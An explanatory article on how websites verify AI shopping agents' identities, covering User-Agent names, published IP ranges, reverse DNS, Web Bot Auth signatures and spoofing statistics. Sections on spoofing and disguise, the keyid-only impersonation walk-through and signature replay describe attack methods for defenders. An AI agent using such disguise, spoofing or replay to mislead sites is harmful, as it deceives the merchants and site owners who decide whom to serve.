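# Machine-readable identity declarations for AI agents

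## What an AI agent can declare about itself

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions on other systems for someone, such as reading web pages, filling in forms, calling online services and placing orders. A machine-readable identity declaration is a statement about an agent that the receiving system can process without a person reading it. It may cover who runs the agent, what the agent can do and who it acts for. Some declarations are just a name in a line of text, which any program can copy, while others carry cryptographic signatures from the agent's own side or from a third party. Three roles recur: the operator, the company or person that runs the agent and controls its keys; the user, the person or organisation the agent acts for; and the verifier, the website, service or other agent that receives a declaration and checks it.

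Suppose a user asks her agent to buy a coffee grinder for less than $150. The agent finds one for $139 on a shop's website and goes to the checkout. The shop receives a series of web requests, each with a network address and a few lines of headers. One header is the User-Agent string, a free-text field in which web software names itself, and any client can put any value in it. The shop has to use this information to decide whether to serve the pages, whether to take the payment, and whom to pursue if the card was stolen.

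Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) counted 480,165 agent sessions on 979 shopping sites on Black Friday, 27 November. Between 18 and 30 November, 10,251 agent sessions included a recorded purchase, though a person may have taken over to pay in some of them.

### Six claims and the evidence for each

Visa runs a scheme under which shopping agents sign their requests to merchants. Its documentation, Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, includes two questions a merchant would want answered: whether the agent acts for a specific, authenticated user, and whether it carries that user's valid instructions to make this purchase. The signed message can include the agent's intent (to look up or buy a specific product), data showing whether the shopper already has an account with the merchant and, optionally, payment information, according to Help Net Security's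 *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*.

That list focuses mainly on the shopper. A fuller one also has to cover the technical system, where different things are easily confused. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent (a model plus its instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. One model can drive many agents, and one agent configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous processes, so evidence about the model does not establish which agent is calling. The table applies similar distinctions to the coffee grinder.

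| Claim | What the agent might declare | What would count as evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which software it is | "Shopping agent, version 2.4" | A short-lived certificate from the platform that runs the process, which checks the process before issuing it | What the process will do next |
| Which operator runs it | "Run by Example AI" | A valid signature under a key that Example AI publishes on its own web domain, or a network address that Example AI lists as its own | Whether Example AI is careful or honest |
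| Which model drives it | "Uses model M" | A record of this run that identifies the model, from a party able to inspect the machine | How the model behaves under this agent's instructions |
| What it can do | "Can search, fill a basket and pay" | The list of tools in force during the visit, and tests by an outside party | How reliably it does these things on this site |
| For which user it acts | "Acting for the holder of account 5512" | A token naming the user, from a service at which the user has signed in | Whether the user knows about this particular visit |
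| What that user allowed | "May buy this grinder today for up to $150" | A grant that the user approved, held by a separate authorisation server and covering this product, price and time | What the user understood when approving it |

The claim about the operator is the easiest of the six to check from outside, because a company can publish a key or an address list that any shop can look up. The claim about the model is among the hardest. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended use and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. This may not matter much for the sale of a coffee grinder, but it would matter more to a hospital or a bank that had approved one model and not another.

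An operator can list an agent's capabilities in an Agent Card, a file in which the agent describes itself to other agents, but a list of tools doesn't show how well the agent uses them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore uses an identity credential to establish who is acting and with what delegated authority, and a separate profile to make a bounded claim about reliability.

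The last row depends on who wrote the record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails an attachment to a press address, and its own log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires the authorisation server to issue a grant naming the recipient and the attachment, and the server's complete log contains no such grant. The email therefore contradicts the firm's claim, despite the logged click. In the shop's case, an agent's message that "the user said yes" is a record written by the party whose authority is in question. A grant from a server the agent does not control is much better evidence, though even that cannot establish what the user had in mind.

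### Identification, authentication and authorisation

These three words describe different achievements, and a good deal of confusion about agents comes from treating one as another.

Identification means that the caller gives a name. An agent that sends "ChatGPT-User" in its User-Agent string has identified itself as OpenAI's on-demand fetcher, a bot that retrieves a page in response to a user's request. Authentication means showing that the name belongs to the caller, for example by checking a signature against OpenAI's key. Authorisation means that the caller is allowed to do what it is trying to do.

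Authenticating an agent does not show that its actions are authorised. If the agent orders twelve grinders, every signature may be valid and the operator may be who it appears to be, even though the user allowed only one. The user must have allowed the purchase, and the shop must allow agents to make purchases at all. Neither can decide for the other. Authorisation does not always require identification, since a shop can accept a gift voucher without knowing who is holding it.

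Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and judged authentication the most mature function. They found authorisation partly solved when one user delegates to one agent, but unsolved when that agent passes the task down a chain of other agents.

### What a signature shows

Authentication on the web increasingly relies on public-key signatures. The operator generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the operator's software uses the private key and the message's bytes to compute a short value, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches those bytes. If a single byte has changed, the check fails, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. A valid signature therefore shows only that a holder of the private key signed these bytes. The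 bytes may contain a false statement, the key may have been stolen, or the sender may be resending a signed message captured from someone else.

In Visa's scheme, the merchant rebuilds the signed string from parts of the request and checks it with the agent's public key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says this process ensures that the agent is authentic and "comes from a trustworthy source". The signature check alone cannot establish that the source is trustworthy. That depends on Visa having approved the agent beforehand, so a merchant who relies on the signature also relies on Visa's approval process. The same reasoning applies to Web Bot Auth, the draft internet standard by which bots sign their web requests.

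A key may not identify a single agent. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities, while 45.6% use shared API keys (the passwords that programs use to call online services) for them. When ten agents share a key, checking it can show at most that one of the ten is calling.

### Why verifiers want declarations, and why operators hesitate

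A verified name is useful to a site even when it reveals nothing about the agent's intentions. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a handle that the site can log, rate limit, allow or block. Without one, a shop that wants to limit an agent to sixty pages a minute must apply the limit to a network address, which many unrelated customers of a cloud provider may share.

Names also let a site write different rules for different purposes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each run separately named bots for collecting training data, indexing pages for search and fetching pages on a user's request (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). A publisher can refuse the training crawler and admit the others. Publishers often do this through robots.txt, a file in which a site asks named bots to stay out of some or all of its pages.

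Identity declarations are harder to use for fraud control. An agent that moves quickly through product pages and completes a checkout may be a customer's assistant or an automated fraud operation, and the two look the same to the shop. The bot-detection company HUMAN Security found that the rates of benign and malicious automation differed by only half of one percent in the traffic it analysed for *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). If a shop can't easily tell the two apart by their behaviour, it has good reason to ask who is behind the agent. The answer may also later help trace a loss to a responsible party.

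Declaring an agent can help or hurt its operator. A declared agent may get through where an anonymous bot would not, and may be exempted from rate limits, but the declaration also gives the site an easy reason to refuse it. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, fetched pages from the 10,000 most popular websites with two clients that differed only in the User-Agent string, one naming a browser and the other ChatGPT-User. The client naming ChatGPT-User received the same page as the browser on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. These declarations were unverified, so the experiment measures what an agent loses by naming itself honestly without proof. An operator that cares mainly about completing its users' tasks can read that result as a reason to identify its agent as an ordinary browser.

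### How much traffic comes from agents

Published figures run from more than half of the web's traffic to a fraction of one percent, mostly because they count different things.

The large figures for bot traffic count all bots. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Cloudflare, a content delivery network (CDN, an intermediary that serves and filters traffic for many sites), put bots at 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. This total includes search engines' crawlers, scrapers and training crawlers, which don't shop on anyone's behalf. It also counts requests, and one person's question can cause many of them. An engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* described a research agent running about 20 searches for a single query.

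Visitor counts, by contrast, show few AI agents. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, found that 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, up to late November 2026, were agents browsing for a person, while 44% were other bots. Packer counted only clients that run JavaScript, as a full browser does, which leaves out the simplest crawlers. The sample comes from a few dozen customers of his own detection service, who probably signed up because they had trouble with bots, so it does not represent the whole web. Still, a seller of agent detection has no obvious motive to report so few agents. Microsoft Clarity's Black Friday count was even lower, with about one agent session for every 1,100 human ones on the shopping sites with the most agent traffic.

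The share is small but has been growing fast. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, on the sites HUMAN Security protects, agent traffic in October 2026 was 2.6 times its September level and roughly eight times its August level. Of those requests, 85% went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout. OpenAI and Meta, whose personal agent Muse launched in September, together sent 89% of the requests. That concentration helps verifiers, because reliable declarations from two companies would cover most of the agent traffic that HUMAN can recognise.

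All these counts probably understate the true number of agents, and nobody can say by how much. Osmonbekov notes that detection systems can measure only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern, and that agents browsing like humans routinely get past them.

### Spoofing and disguise

An agent can mislead a shop about its identity in two ways: spoofing, where it claims to be a particular agent or operator that it is not, and disguise, where it declares nothing and presents itself as an ordinary browser.

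HUMAN Security's *The CISO’s Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* reports that a significant portion of the requests claiming to come from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots in 2025 did not originate from those operators' infrastructure. It says spoofers use these trusted names to gain exemption from rate limits and access rules. HUMAN sells protection against such spoofing, and "significant" is imprecise, but spoofing is easy because the attacker only has to type another company's name into a text field.

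AI agents often pass as ordinary web browsers by design, without any fraud. According to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*, Perplexity's and OpenAI's AI browsers, Comet and Atlas, present themselves as browsers, and Anthropic's Claude extension presents itself as Chrome. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, however, signs its requests. In a shop's standard analytics, a price-comparison agent that views one product 40 times in an hour looks the same as 40 separate human visits.

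The remedies differ because a spoofed declaration contains something to check. If a request carries OpenAI's name, the shop can test it against OpenAI's published addresses or keys, and a false claim fails. A disguised agent names no operator, so the shop has no published addresses or keys to test it against. Refusing every unsigned request would stop it, but would also turn away nearly every human customer. The shop can only infer whether a visitor is an agent from the network address, the client's technical traits and its behaviour over time. Addresses help with agents that run in data centres. In a sample of Muse traffic that Pogorelec describes, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and CDN infrastructure. Addresses help far less with an extension that runs in the user's browser and uses the user's own connection.

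A shop can also try to make declaring worthwhile by giving agents that prove their names service at least as good as browsers get. Stricter name checks stop spoofers from using OpenAI's name, but they don't give agents a reason to declare themselves, and some spoofers will presumably respond by sending no name.

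## Checking a claimed name by network address

The oldest way to test a claimed name is to compare it with the network address the request came from. Sites devised this check for search crawlers about twenty years ago, and CDNs now apply it to AI agents.

### From the name to the address

OpenAI publishes the User-Agent string of ChatGPT-User as "Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko); compatible; ChatGPT-User/1.0", followed by a link to its documentation. Most of that is browser boilerplate, and the bot's name appears only in "ChatGPT-User/1.0". A site can easily search its logs for the name and write a rule based on it, but a spoofer can copy it just as easily.

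The field also has to identify both the browser and the agent using it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard from engineers at Cloudflare and Google, points out that an agent driving a Chromium browser may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even when it is also trying to identify itself to sites as an agent.

An address is harder to fake than a name because the site sends its page to the address the request came from, and a client must be able to receive data there to read the page. Operators therefore publish lists of the addresses their bots use, and OpenAI keeps a separate file for each bot. The lists give ranges instead of single addresses. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) quotes one range from OpenAI's list for ChatGPT-User, 40.84.221.208/28. These addresses have 32 bits, and the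 "/28" means that the first 28 are fixed. The remaining four can take 16 values, so the range runs from 40.84.221.208 to 40.84.221.223.

No standard governs these files yet. In April, Illyes (2026) proposed one in *A JSON-Based Format for Publishing IP Ranges of Automated HTTP Clients*, a draft set to expire in October. Each file would contain its creation time and a list of IP ranges, optionally labelled with the bots that use them. Operators would refresh the file at least every 24 hours, and sites would fetch it about once a day.

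Google (2006) at first declined to publish a list of Googlebot's addresses. Its crawl team had moved Googlebot to new addresses a couple of years earlier and had struggled to alert site owners whose software relied on the old range. Google instead recommended checking through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as googlebot.com into network addresses.

Forward-confirmed reverse DNS checks a claimed name with two lookups. The reverse lookup starts from the client's address and returns a name. Whoever holds the address controls that record, so a spammer can make his own address return a name ending in googlebot.com. The forward lookup then starts from that name and returns an address. Only Google can edit the records of googlebot.com, so this lookup won't return the spammer's address. A pass proves that the address holder and the domain holder agree, according to Ipregistry's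 *rDNS Lookup and rDNS Check*, but it doesn't show what the client intends to do.

### One request through the three checks

Suppose the shop's log shows a request for the coffee grinder's page from the address 66.249.66.1, with "Googlebot" in the User-Agent string.

1. The shop compares the string with the one Google publishes. They match, which shows only that the client knows the name.
2. The shop downloads Google's current list for its common crawlers and looks for a range that includes the address. The sample file in Illyes's draft contains 66.249.64.0/20, which covers 4,096 addresses up to 66.249.79.255. If Google's list contains that range, the request passes.
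3. The shop runs a reverse lookup on 66.249.66.1 and gets `crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com`. The name has the right ending. A forward lookup on it returns 66.249.66.1, the address in the log, so the request passes again.

Google uses this address as an example in its current instructions, which recommend the lookups for occasional checks and the lists for bulk checks. The instructions say that a request from Google can have a name ending in googlebot.com, google.com or googleusercontent.com, but some names under googleusercontent.com belong to software that Google Cloud customers run, such as a website that fetches news feeds for its readers. If a request claims to be from Googlebot, its address should resolve to a name ending in googlebot.com.

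A ChatGPT-User request from 40.84.221.210 passes the string check, and it passes the list check if OpenAI still lists the range that HUMAN Security quoted. The shop cannot verify the request by reverse lookup, because OpenAI's documentation does not name a domain to compare the result with. A missing reverse record would not be suspicious. Ipregistry describes that as normal for cloud addresses and advises readers to treat it as missing information.

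A request from 40.84.221.0 that names ChatGPT-User fails the list check, even though the first three numbers of its address match those of a listed address. HUMAN Security counted more than 14,000 such requests from that address. A site that checks its logs by eye, or checks only the larger address block, would accept them.

Many sites leave this check to their CDN. Cloudflare either fetches the operator's list of addresses or runs reverse lookups on addresses that send requests under the bot's name, according to its *IP validation*. Bunny, a smaller CDN, runs both reverse and forward lookups before it trusts a bot, according to its *Verified bots*.

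### How address checks go wrong

Many agents run on rented machines. HUMAN Security found that verified ChatGPT-User traffic came only from one Microsoft Azure network, which also serves many other customers. An online shop that checks only the network therefore admits anyone with an Azure account who copies the ChatGPT-User name.

Exact ranges are a stricter test, but Meunier and Major describe how ownership of the addresses is layered. The cloud platform owns and lists the addresses, the agent's operator lists them again, and little ties the operator's list to the company actually renting the machines. Also, if OpenAI gives up an address and the provider reassigns it, a shop with an old copy of OpenAI's list will accept the new tenant as ChatGPT-User.

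Published address lists also omit some genuine addresses. In *[bug] unpublished IP addresses*, the developer msandersfresha (2026) reported seven addresses that were connecting to a chat app from ChatGPT but were missing from OpenAI's list for connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services. Another user added eleven ranges, and OpenAI updated the list on 8 July to cover them all. Until then, any service that strictly enforced the list would have refused genuine requests. One person replied that the ranges were "best effort" and strongly recommended mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate when it connects.

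Sometimes the address list fails to load. *Cannot access chatgpt-user.json* describes a site owner who got an error message instead of OpenAI's file, while another user could open it. A shop whose software treats a failed download as an empty list would reject every real ChatGPT-User request until the next successful download.

Getting addresses of their own is harder for small operators. Cloudflare's list method requires a fixed and limited set of addresses that only the bot's owner uses. Google can easily meet that condition, but a start-up whose agent shares cloud machines with other customers can't unless it pays for dedicated addresses. Without them, it has no address evidence to offer, even if it is truthful about its name. Meunier and Major say that buying a block of addresses is expensive, slow and requires specialist knowledge, and that the block may come with a bad reputation from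 earlier use. They have reason to stress these difficulties because they are proposing an alternative, but the exclusivity rule is Cloudflare's own.

A matching address identifies only a network. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* states that an address list does not identify a specific user or workspace, and advises services to refetch the files regularly because the ranges change. Cloudflare adds that a site may trust the company running a shared agent service without trusting everyone who directs it. If a thief asks ChatGPT to look up a shop's most expensive grinder, the request is a genuine ChatGPT-User request and passes every applicable check.

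### How often clients use a false name

Estimates of spoofing depend heavily on how the analyst identifies false requests. HUMAN Security compared two weeks of its customers' traffic from July 2025 with the documentation of 16 AI crawlers and scrapers, and classed 5.7% of the requests as spoofed. The share was 16.5% for ChatGPT-User, which had about 2 million spoofed requests a day and 10.1 million verified ones.

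Nearly all of those 2 million came from the same Azure network as the verified traffic, some from addresses just outside the listed ranges. HUMAN Security concludes that spoofers deliberately rent machines close to OpenAI's to slip past loose checks. Unlisted OpenAI machines would produce the same pattern, and the connector episode shows that OpenAI's lists can have gaps. The suspect traffic stayed flat while the verified traffic rose and fell with use, which favours HUMAN's explanation. But a steady background process at OpenAI would look flat too, so the 16.5% is better read as the share that failed a list check.

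An innocent explanation is less likely in HUMAN's other main case. One customer's blog received more than 7,000 requests a day, spread over more than 10,000 addresses on a single CDN's network. Most of the requests used the names of Perplexity's, Mistral's and OpenAI's fetchers. Three competitors are unlikely to have sent their bots to one blog from the same few address ranges.

Kim, Bock, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, found much lower rates in their own institution's web logs, without using address lists. Where more than 90% of a bot's requests came from one network, they flagged requests from other networks as probable spoofing. This flagged 33 of 9,103 requests naming Googlebot (0.4%) and 381 of 15,132 naming Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu (2.5%). They note that the method cannot establish whether any single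 request is spoofed, and that their institution was already filtering out some fakes. The method also cannot detect spoofing from the bot's main network, where HUMAN Security found nearly all of its suspect ChatGPT-User traffic.

The most prominent figures for 2026 come from *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) by DataDome, which sells bot protection to large companies. The report counted 16.4 million requests falsely naming Meta-externalagent, Meta's training crawler, and 7.9 million falsely naming ChatGPT-User. It found the highest rate of fraud for PerplexityBot, at nearly 2.4% of requests using that name. The accompanying chart covers February.

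The millions of false requests are few compared with the 7.9 billion AI agent requests DataDome recorded in January and February together. DataDome gives no totals for each agent, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. In February, Meta-externalagent made up nearly 25% of what DataDome calls top AI agent traffic, and ChatGPT-User made up 19.1%. If half of the 7.9 billion requests came in February, and these percentages apply to all AI agent traffic that month, then about 1.7% of the requests naming Meta-externalagent were false, as were about 1% of those naming ChatGPT-User. Both estimates are below PerplexityBot's 2.4%, which is consistent with PerplexityBot having the highest rate.

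That would put DataDome's rate for ChatGPT-User at about a sixteenth of HUMAN Security's. Spoofing may have declined between July 2025 and February 2026, or the two companies' customers may attract different visitors. The companies may also have used different tests, but outsiders can't check this because DataDome does not disclose how it identified spoofed requests. It could have used address lists, reverse lookups, the client's behaviour or a combination. The press release for the report, DataDome's *Businesses struggle to identify AI agent traffic* (2026), repeats the counts without explaining the method and ends by promoting the company's bot protection.

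DataDome also sent requests with false AI agent names to roughly 700,000 of the most visited websites. Most returned the page, and DataDome concluded that a spoofed string is "effectively a free pass" on most sites, though a site that serves everyone would return the page whatever name the request gave. Chen and colleagues found that 21.6% of sites refused requests from a campus network that falsely named a search crawler, while only 0.2% refused a control request naming Chrome. A false crawler name therefore often gets the page, but less reliably than a browser's name.

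### Unverified requests in one site's log

Site owners who want to measure spoofing themselves will probably start with their CDN's logs, which mark each request from a known bot as verified or not. Counting every unverified request as fake can greatly overstate spoofing, as figures in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (Watanabe and Nakayashiki, 2026) show. Watanabe and Nakayashiki run Glasp, a site with pages summarising YouTube videos, and analysed its Cloudflare logs for the four weeks to 23 November 2026. For each bot, they report the share of requests that Cloudflare had not verified, and the share that were both unverified and from outside the networks they had listed for that bot, meaning the operator's own networks and the clouds it is known to use.

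| Name in the request | Unverified | Unverified and from outside the listed networks |
|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | 45.3% | 1.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 50.6% | 1.0% |
| bingbot | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| PerplexityBot | 91.6% | 5.4% |
| Claude-User | 99.8% | 13.1% |
| Perplexity-User | 100% | 99.1% |

Most of the unverified Googlebot entries look like duplicates. Among those from Google's own network, 85.3% had a verified Googlebot entry for the same page within one minute. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the search crawlers visit many of Glasp's pages less than once a month. A spoofer would have had to know which page Googlebot was about to fetch, and when. ChatGPT-User shows a similar pattern, with nearly equal numbers of verified requests and unverified requests from its listed network over the four weeks. Watanabe and Nakayashiki conclude that these unverified entries are probably second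 log entries for the same visits, though they don't know what causes them.

Duplicate requests can inflate a spoofing rate. Suppose a log has 1,000 requests naming Googlebot, in the same proportions as Glasp's. Cloudflare verified 547 of them, and counting the other 453 as spoofed gives a rate of 45.3%. Only 14 of the 453 came from outside Google's networks. Of the remaining 439, about 374 duplicate a verified request, if the 85.3% holds for requests as it does for log entries. Removing those duplicates leaves 626 requests, and the 14 from outside Google's networks are 2.2% of them. Even if the 65 unverified requests from Google's networks that have no verified duplicate were also spoofed, the rate would be 12.6%.

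The 2.2% is also only an estimate of the true rate. Some of the 14 may be genuine requests from an address missing from the list. For bots that run in rented clouds, the check can also miss spoofers, because a spoofer renting from the same provider counts as inside the listed networks. The figures come from one site, whose owners ran the study and published shares but withheld the totals.

A genuine bot can also be unverified because Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires good behavior as well as honest identification. For instance, the bot must obey robots.txt and keep to a reasonable request rate. A bot can also lose its verified status if its operator adds a block of addresses that the application did not mention. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified list after accusing it of crawling sites in disguise, as The Decoder's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of secretly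 crawling sites despite explicit blocks* reported. The removal did not make PerplexityBot's requests fake. It also can't fully explain Glasp's 91.6%, because Cloudflare verified the remaining 8.4% in late 2026.

A shop that keeps its own records would do better with three labels than two: confirmed, contradicted and undetermined. A request under the name Googlebot is contradicted if the forward and reverse DNS records for its address disagree. A request under the name of a small operator with no published addresses is undetermined, and how to treat it is a matter of policy.

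Cloudflare verified none of the requests made to Glasp under the name Perplexity-User, and 99.1% of them came from outside the networks listed for it. Watanabe and Nakayashiki can't tell whether these came from Perplexity's agents running elsewhere or from other clients using the name. A signature could settle that, since it can be checked wherever the request comes from.

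## Signing web requests with Web Bot Auth

An operator that signs its requests can prove its name from any machine, including a rented one it shares with others. Web Bot Auth is the draft standard for signing ordinary web requests. Meunier and Major intend it to let a site recognize a party it has dealt with before and, if the site wants, tie that party to a domain name. The two sides need no earlier contact, so an agent does not have to set up a password with every site it might visit.

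Web Bot Auth adds little cryptography of its own. It is a restricted form of HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing parts of a web request that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for internet protocols, published as RFC 9421 in February 2024. The signature travels in the request's headers, so it can pass through a content delivery network (CDN) to a shop's own server, which can check it again. Under mutual TLS, a client certificate proves identity only to the machine at the other end of the connection, which is usually the CDN when a shop uses one.

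### From key pair to checked signature

Suppose a company called Example AI runs the agent that is buying the coffee grinder.

1. Example AI generates a key pair and keeps the private key secret. Under Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a setup guide for operators, the keys must be for Ed25519, a common signature scheme whose signatures are 64 bytes long.
2. Example AI publishes the public key in a key directory, a JSON file on its domain at the path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
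3. For each request, the agent's software chooses which parts to sign and adds three headers. `Signature-Agent` gives the address that leads to the key directory, `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts and some conditions, and `Signature` holds the signature itself.
4. The shop, or its CDN, reads the address in `Signature-Agent` and fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The shop selects the key that `Signature-Input` names, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature against that text and key.

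Most requests need no fetch, because the shop can use its stored copy of the directory. If even the signature check would cause too much delay, a site can send the page first and check afterwards, according to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Any penalty then applies to the caller's later requests. That would work for a product page, but a shop should check the signature before taking a payment.

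If a request arrives unsigned, the shop can refuse it with status code 403 and an `Accept-Signature` header listing the parts that must be signed. An agent that supports the protocol can then retry with a signature.

### A signed request, line by line

Meunier and Major provide worked examples, called test vectors, with which programmers can test their software. In this one, an agent sends a request to example.com. The first lines name that site and the address where the agent keeps its keys:

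```
Host: example.com
Signature-Agent: agent2="https://signature-agent.test"
```

The next header begins with a list of the parts that the signature covers:

```
Signature-Input: sig2=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="agent2")
```

The same header goes on to give the conditions, and the signature itself comes last. Dots replace the middle of two long values.

```
  ;created=1735689600
  ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"
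  ;alg="ed25519"
  ;expires=4889289600
  ;nonce="n9p433xm...YsauiA=="
  ;tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig2=:RdNFx5Bj...EwYCCg==:
```

The listing omits the request's method, such as GET, and the path of the page because this signature does not cover them.

The agent does not sign these headers as they stand. It signs a short text called the signature base, which has one line for each covered part and a last line for the conditions. Here it has three lines:

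1. `"@authority": example.com` names the site that the agent is addressing.
2. `"signature-agent";key="agent2": "https://signature-agent.test"` gives the address of the agent's keys.
3. `"@signature-params":` introduces a copy of everything that follows `sig2=` in `Signature-Input`, so nobody can extend the expiry time without breaking the signature.

| Item | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
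| authority | example.com | Ties the signature to one site |
| created | 1735689600 | Gives the time of signing in seconds since the start of 1970, here midnight UTC on 1 January 2025 |
| expires | 4889289600 | Gives the time after which the signature is no longer valid, here 8 December 2124 |
| keyid | poqkLGiy...r0U | Selects the key: it is a hash of the public key, known as its thumbprint |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Lets a verifier ignore signatures that serve other purposes |

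The protocol requires all five, except that an agent may sign the page's full address instead of the authority. The other two items are optional. The `alg` item names the signature scheme, and `nonce` is a random value that the agent should use only once.

The verifier builds the same text from the request that reached it. If someone has forwarded the headers to a different shop, the first line contains the wrong name and the check fails. A dishonest shop therefore can't use the signatures it receives to impersonate the agent elsewhere, though it could do so with a password the agent used everywhere.

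Copying the draft's examples requires some care. The example signature's expiry date is a century away only to keep the example from going out of date. The signature is labeled `sig2` and its `Signature-Agent` entry is labeled `agent2`, although the current rules require the two labels to match. A sample key directory elsewhere in the draft lists the same public key under a different thumbprint, which can't be right because the thumbprint is computed from the key. The example's private key is also public, so anyone can sign with it, and Meunier and Major advise verifiers to reject it.

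### Why the identifier is a URL

Operators replace their keys from time to time. If the shop tied its records to a key, it would no longer recognize Example AI after each replacement. Meunier and Major therefore use the URL from which the verifier obtained the key as the identifier. To rotate its keys, Example AI publishes the new key next to the old one, starts signing with the new key, and then removes the old one. The URL stays the same, so the shop's rate limits and other rules for Example AI still apply.

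A URL in a header is only a claim until the verifier has fetched it and found a key there that verifies the request. After that, the verifier holds a pair: a URL and a key that the URL publishes. It has to store and look up the two together, because looking up the keyid alone opens the way to impersonation:

1. A thief publishes his own key at thief.test and sends the shop a properly signed request that names thief.test. The shop fetches his directory and stores his key under its keyid.
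2. The thief sends a second request, signed with the same key, but names example-ai.test in `Signature-Agent`.
3. The shop searches its store for the keyid and finds the thief's key. The signature is valid, because the thief wrote the false URL himself and signed it. The shop logs the request as Example AI's.

Example AI cannot detect or stop this because the shop never fetches Example AI's directory, so changing or removing keys there has no effect. A shop that looks up the pair finds no entry for example-ai.test with that key, so it fetches Example AI's directory. The key is not there either, so the shop does not attribute the request to Example AI.

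The value of a URL as an identifier depends on who controls it. By default, `Signature-Agent` contains only a domain, and the verifier adds a fixed path reserved for the domain's operator. Two newer options let the header point to a key file or a metadata document at any path. If a website lets customers upload files, any customer could have uploaded that key file or document. The encrypted connection authenticates the website but not the file's author.

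Even a domain may not show who runs a bot. The keys for Browser Run, a Cloudflare service that rents out browsers in the cloud, are on a subdomain of workers.dev, where Cloudflare's customers also host their own software. The signature doesn't show that this address is Cloudflare's, but a shop can find that out from Cloudflare's public listing of bots.

Public keys are easy to copy, so a thief could also put Example AI's key in his own directory. He couldn't sign requests with it, but he might try to register the directory under his own name. To prevent this, Cloudflare requires the directory's server to sign its response with the private key for each public key listed, which the thief wouldn't have. Meunier and Major recommend the same proof but have made it optional when the verifier fetches the directory directly.

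### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at the URL signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised.

When an agent runs in a rented browser, its operator can remain unknown. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category of "signed agents", in which an end user directs the agent and the platform that supplies the browser signs the requests. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, one such platform, signs its browser traffic with a single service key, so a shop can't tell one customer's agent from another's. Amazon plans to give its customers separate keys, but even then the method will not identify individual users, as Cloudflare points out.

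The draft allows two parties to sign the same request. In one example, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature that also covers the agent's. The shop can then see that the browser service forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but it can't conclude that the agent authorised the service to act for it. Cloudflare is experimenting with a simpler method, in which an intermediary it trusts names the operator behind a request in a plain `Forwarded` header. The shop then relies on the intermediary to name the operator correctly.

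Whether an agent is benign depends on how it behaves. An operator can sign every request while overloading a site or testing stolen cards on it, and can abandon a URL that has a bad reputation. In *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), Cloudflare therefore announces continuous checks on whether verified bots obey robots.txt and respect the HTTP status code 429, which a site returns when a client sends too many requests.

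The draft does not cover authorisation, delegation or users' identities. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on the same signatures to fill part of that gap.

A signature does not show that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity, much as a program can use a person's password. This matters little to a shop selling grinders, but a service meant only for agents might want separate evidence that a model is taking part.

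### Replaying a captured signature

The signature in the test vector covers the site's name but not the method, path or body. Anyone who obtains the three headers can attach them to a different request to example.com, and the check will pass until the signature expires. Encryption hides headers in transit, so an attacker would have to get them from a log file, an intermediary or a tool someone has pasted them into.

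The danger depends heavily on the signature's lifetime. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours, while according to Cloudflare's guide a minute is often enough. Suppose the shop allows each signed agent 60 requests a minute, and the thief captures one of Example AI's signatures just after it is created. He can send up to 86,400 requests in Example AI's name if the signature lasts 24 hours (60 × 1,440 minutes), but only 60 if it lasts one minute. In both cases, he also uses up the allowance that Example AI's real customers need.

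Those requests can differ from the original. If the agent signed only the authority when it requested the grinder's page, the thief can reuse the signature to post an order at the checkout. He would still need a card or a logged-in account, but the shop's records would point to Example AI.

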